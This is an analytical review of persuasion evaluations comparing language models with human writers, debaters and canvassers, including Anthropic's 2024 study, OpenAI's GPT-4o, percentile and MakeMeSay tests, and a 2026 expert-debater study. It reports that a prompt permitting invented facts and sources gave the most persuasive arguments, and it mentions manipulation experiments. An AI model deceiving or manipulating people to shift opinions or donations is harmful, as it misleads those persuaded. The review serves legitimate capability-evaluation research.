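In April 2024, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which compared five of its models from three generations. Participants rated a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support), read an argument of about 250 words in favour of it, and rated the claim again. Each model's score was the average change in rating. Anthropic chose 28 topics on which few people have settled views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim for each side.

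Anthropic had each model write arguments under four prompts and averaged the results. The prompts asked for a compelling case, logical reasoning, a mix of rhetorical techniques, or an argument that could include invented facts and sources. The last prompt produced the most persuasive arguments overall. For comparison, three participants wrote arguments for each claim, and the most persuasive author received a bonus.

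Among the larger models, Claude 2 scored higher than Claude 1.3, and Claude 3 Opus scored higher than both. Among the smaller ones, Claude 3 Haiku scored higher than Claude Instant 1.2. The comparison between releases is fair, because all five models argued for the same claims under the same prompts, but it is small. If the models had been equally persuasive, both groups would still have scored in order of release one time in twelve by chance. Anthropic's chart shows error bars of one standard error, about half as wide as 95% confidence intervals, so the differences between successive models may look more certain than they are.

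The human writers, who had no particular expertise in persuasion, scored highest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus was not statistically significant. If each prompt produced one argument per claim, Opus wrote 224 arguments. Three people rated each argument, which makes 672 ratings for Opus and 504 for the human writers. By a standard power calculation, samples of that size have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.17 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller human lead.

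Anthropic's control group read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and barely changed its ratings. This shows that participants weren't answering at random, but they could still have changed their ratings out of politeness on topics where they were unsure.

Anthropic released all the arguments and ratings. It has since retired Claude 3 Opus, but a tester could still show the model's published arguments to new participants alongside arguments from a current model. This would be one of the cheapest ways to link a 2024 result to a new one.

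### OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o on voters

OpenAI also compared its models with people in 2024, but against tougher human baselines. For text, it measured how much GPT-4o's articles and chatbots changed people's opinions on political topics, and compared this with the effect of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was no more persuasive overall, though it outperformed the professionals in three of twelve cases.

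OpenAI compared how persuasive GPT-4o and humans were by voice, in a study of more than 3,800 people in US states where one party was expected to win the Senate race comfortably. Participants listened to an audio clip or had a spoken conversation, and OpenAI measured how this changed which party they would hypothetically support. GPT-4o's clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. A week later, the AI's measured effect was 0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips, so little or none of it seems to have lasted.

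These ratios are hard to compare with later results, because a ratio alone doesn't give the size of either effect. The later experiments with expert persuaders also used typed conversation, so they don't show whether AI has become as persuasive as people in speech.

### OpenAI's percentile series

OpenAI's longest series of results based on human ratings came from its percentile test on ChangeMyView posts. Human evaluators rated replies by people and models on a scale of 1 to 5, and OpenAI used 3,000 ratings to calculate how often a randomly chosen model reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human one.

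The news site AiNews gives these figures:

| Model | Percentile |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 38 |
| o1-mini | 77 |
| o3-mini | 82 |
| o1 | high 80s |

The early gain is large. If the ratings followed bell curves of equal spread, GPT-3.5's average reply would be about 0.4 standard deviations below the average human reply, and o3-mini's would be about 1.3 above it. But onlookers gave these ratings, so they don't show that the later models would have changed more minds.

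After that early gain, OpenAI's published descriptions hardly change. The document that accompanied o1 placed GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1-mini and o1 roughly between the 80th and 90th percentiles. The *o3 mini system card* (2025) put o3-mini in the same range, as the *deep research system card* (February 2025) did for deep research, a product that searches the web and writes long reports. On the same bell-curve assumption, this range covers about 0.6 standard deviations, so a model could improve considerably without leaving it.

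The percentile is also easy to misread. A typical human reply would score 50 on this measure and o3-mini scored over 80, yet OpenAI's summary described the model's arguments as about as persuasive as human-written text. The wording may be cautious because OpenAI's baseline consisted of replies it had selected as persuasive, but "human-level" means little unless readers know which humans OpenAI meant.

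Another test in the same document compares releases more directly. Two OpenAI models each wrote a short political message for social media from the same prompt, supporting the same side, and people chose the more persuasive one. They chose o1's message over GPT-4o's in 53.3% of comparisons, equivalent to a lead of only 23 Elo points. o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o. OpenAI used the latest deployed version of GPT-4o as the reference, so repeating the test after an update would have compared new models with a different version.

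Results from OpenAI's two games are even less orderly. In MakeMeSay, o3-mini won 73% of games before its safety training. In the following month's document, which left out versions without safety training, o3-mini won 62%. Deep research won only 24%, less than GPT-4o, and OpenAI states that it did not refuse the task. The drop from o3-mini to deep research may not reflect a general decline in persuasiveness, because a product built to write long reports may be bad at steering a short chat.

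In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering its approach to persuasion, arguing that the risk depends on personalisation, distribution and repeated exposure as well as a model's ability to write persuasive text. Two months later, it removed persuasion from the categories its safety framework tracks, so deep research's percentile is probably one of the last in the series. The argument is reasonable, but OpenAI could have tested those other factors and kept running the old test. Without the old test, o1 and its successors can't be compared on a common scale.

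### From no difference to a lead over advertisements

In 2025, Hölbling and colleagues combined seven studies that compared language models with human persuaders and, according to Linch, found no significant difference in performance. The average difference can be close to zero even if AI is clearly more persuasive in some studies and clearly less persuasive in others. It is also a poor measure of change over time, because seven studies are too few to separate the effect of newer models from the effects of format, topic and choice of human persuaders.

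Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim, that recent gains in general capability have made language models substantially more persuasive. They contrast the four models that beat the campaign advertisement in August 2025 with Claude 3.5, which had shown no significant lead over human persuasion in the earlier experiment.

AI's lead over the advertisement may have grown, but the two experiments don't establish this. One significant result and one non-significant result could both come from the same underlying gap. To show an increase, researchers would have to test whether the leads in the two experiments differ by more than chance, and rule out changes in the participants and the advertisement as the cause.

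The capability explanation also fits poorly with the ranking of the newer models. Chen and colleagues cite xAI's report that Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of academic knowledge, about twice the score of OpenAI's o3. Yet Grok 4 was among the least persuasive models in August and came last in November. They also cite analysts who saw Gemini 3 as the largest jump in general performance in over half a year, but the model came third of four in November. Capability may still raise persuasiveness on average, but with so few models, differences in post-training could hide the effect.

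Chen and colleagues included Grok 4 in both of their experiments, so it can serve as an anchor for comparing Claude's results between them. This comparison doesn't settle whether Claude improved, because the interval for its estimated gain includes zero.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026; since revised) makes the most demanding human comparison. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other universities, and reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. The 6,923 persuadees had 18,978 conversations and weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a model.

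The six AI models were ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. In the three experiments on opinions, every model received the information prompt.

#### The human persuaders

The researchers worked hard to find and prepare strong opponents. Besides 132 ordinary Prolific users, the first experiment included 87 of the best performers from a separate three-week tournament with 1,154 competitors. It also included 56 debaters, four of them world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

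The debaters chose the ten policy stances they expected to argue best. The researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered a top prize of £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation. AI still led them by 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). The third experiment used 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their career. AI led them by 5.9 points (4.3 to 7.5).

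Even the most persuasive individuals seem to have been less persuasive than AI. Across 318 estimates of individual persuaders' effects in the first two experiments, the highest was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for AI. Some debaters were counted twice because they returned after coaching. AI also led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

#### Coaching and limits on the AI

For the second experiment, 43 debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved opinion, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and AI still led them by 4.1 points.

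The gap closed when the researchers made the AI's messages shorter and slower. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The researchers therefore limited the AI in another group to about 51 words per message and made it wait about 92 seconds. This AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

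The models didn't reliably keep to the requested length, so the researchers set a new target for each model every day:

next target = (debaters' average − *p* × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of the planned conversations already collected. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations and the debaters' average was 51, its next target would be 45 words. This makes the model's overall average match the debaters', although individual messages can still be longer or shorter than a debater's.

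The limits cut checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Participants' ratings fell most for how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned from it. Both results suggest that AI's lead comes from supplying more information. But the researchers changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't show how much each mattered.

The chat software may also have widened the gap, because nobody could paste text and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. The researchers acknowledge that people might work faster where they can paste in prepared answers. Many professional persuaders have such answers ready, so the tie between humans and a slowed AI may reflect some real campaigns better than the 4-point gap does.

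#### Donations and lasting effects

In the donation experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the model to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

In the June version of the article, the AI raised donations by 17.2 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 6.4 pence. In the revised version, the figures are 21.3 and 6.6 pence, so the AI's lead grew from 10.8 to 14.7 pence without a new experiment. The AI is clearly ahead in both versions, but comparisons with later results should state which version they use.

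The researchers surveyed the participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversation for the first two experiments and about five months for the others. The effects on opinion had shrunk substantially for both AI and human persuaders. When participants received a new £1 bonus, the conversations no longer had a detectable effect on donations. The researchers preregistered the four experiments but not this survey.

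#### What the study shows about newer models

The main results combine the models, so they show that the models were more persuasive than people but don't measure progress from one release to the next. The researchers say they chose Claude Opus 4.6 for the donation experiment because it consistently performed best.

They also found no meaningful differences between the estimates from the three opinion experiments, although developers released some of the models while the study was under way. If those models had been far more persuasive than the older ones, AI's effect would probably have risen in the later experiments, though a rise of a point or two could have gone unnoticed.

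### Comparisons within one experiment

The most reliable evidence of change comes from tests that compared an older and a newer model under the same conditions. The table lists the main tests where both models came from the same company.

| Older model | Newer model | Measure | Result for the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1.3 and Claude 2 | Claude 3 Opus | opinion change after reading a text | higher |
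| Claude Instant 1.2 | Claude 3 Haiku | opinion change after reading a text | higher |
| GPT-4o | o1 | people's choice between two messages | won 53.3% |
| GPT-4o | o3-mini | people's choice between two messages | lower |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | GPT-4o, March 2025 | opinion change after a conversation | about 3 points higher |
| GPT-4o | deep research | MakeMeSay, with a simulated persuadee | lower |

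Newer models were more persuasive in four of the six cases. The two exceptions were a small model and a specialised product, and neither was a straightforward replacement for GPT-4o. This is moderately good evidence that new general-purpose models have tended to be more persuasive than the ones they replaced. The gains vary too much to give a yearly rate. One was close to zero, while the newer version of GPT-4o had an effect more than a third larger than the older version's.

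The cases may also be unrepresentative, because developers chose which of their own models to compare and publish. No model in the table is more recent than March 2025, so the table can't show whether the tendency continued after that. The cases also don't show that persuasiveness rises steadily as models become more capable overall. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested single messages from 24 models, the two most advanced were not significantly more persuasive than a far smaller one.

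### Comparisons across experiments

The apparent rise from ordinary writers to champion debaters rests on comparisons between experiments.

| Test | Format | Human comparison | AI's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 250-word text | texts by non-experts | no significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | articles and chatbots | articles by professionals | no better overall |
| OpenAI, 2024 | spoken conversation | spoken conversation | 65% of the human effect |
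| Chen and colleagues, August 2025 | typed conversation | 43-second advertisement | 1.5 times the human effect |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2025–26 | typed conversation | elite debaters, typing | 1.6 times the human effect |

AI did no better than people in the three tests from 2024 but was clearly ahead in the two later ones, even though the elite debaters were probably the strongest human group. This makes it more likely that the models really improved. But the format also changed. Both later tests used typed conversation, in which a model can write several times as much as a person can write or an advertisement can contain, so early models might also have won in that format.

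The UK results allow a rough comparison between AI and elite debaters. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.4 to 8.6 points in three studies by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. About a year later, elite debaters moved it by 8.3 points, on the same kind of scale and against the same kind of control group. If the experiments were comparable, AI had already reached the level of elite debaters by 2024, even though it did no better than ordinary or professional writers in that year's tests.

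The same comparison suggests that progress since then has been limited. AI scored 13.9 points in the first two expert experiments, about 5 points above the older GPT-4o score. But that older score averages eight prompts, and in the first UK study the information prompt did about 2 points better than the average prompt. The remaining difference of roughly 3 points may reflect newer models, different issues, and conversations that lasted 14 minutes instead of 9. The later experiments also included ChatGPT-4o, so researchers could use it as a common reference point if they confirmed that its version matched one from the earlier studies.

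Results for the latest models are even harder to compare with earlier ones. Dementaviciute and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude-Fable-5.1, but with simulated persuadees and automatic judges. Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments used human participants, but they compared different instructions to a model and a baseline without AI, so they provide little evidence about differences between releases. Linch notes that academic studies lag well behind new models, and tentatively suggests that 2026 models are somewhat more persuasive than earlier ones.

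The results across experiments fit that view. They support the conclusion that AI has become more persuasive relative to people in typed conversation, but they aren't enough to estimate how quickly. They are also consistent with models having improved only modestly after 2024 while researchers found better ways to bring out what the models could already do.
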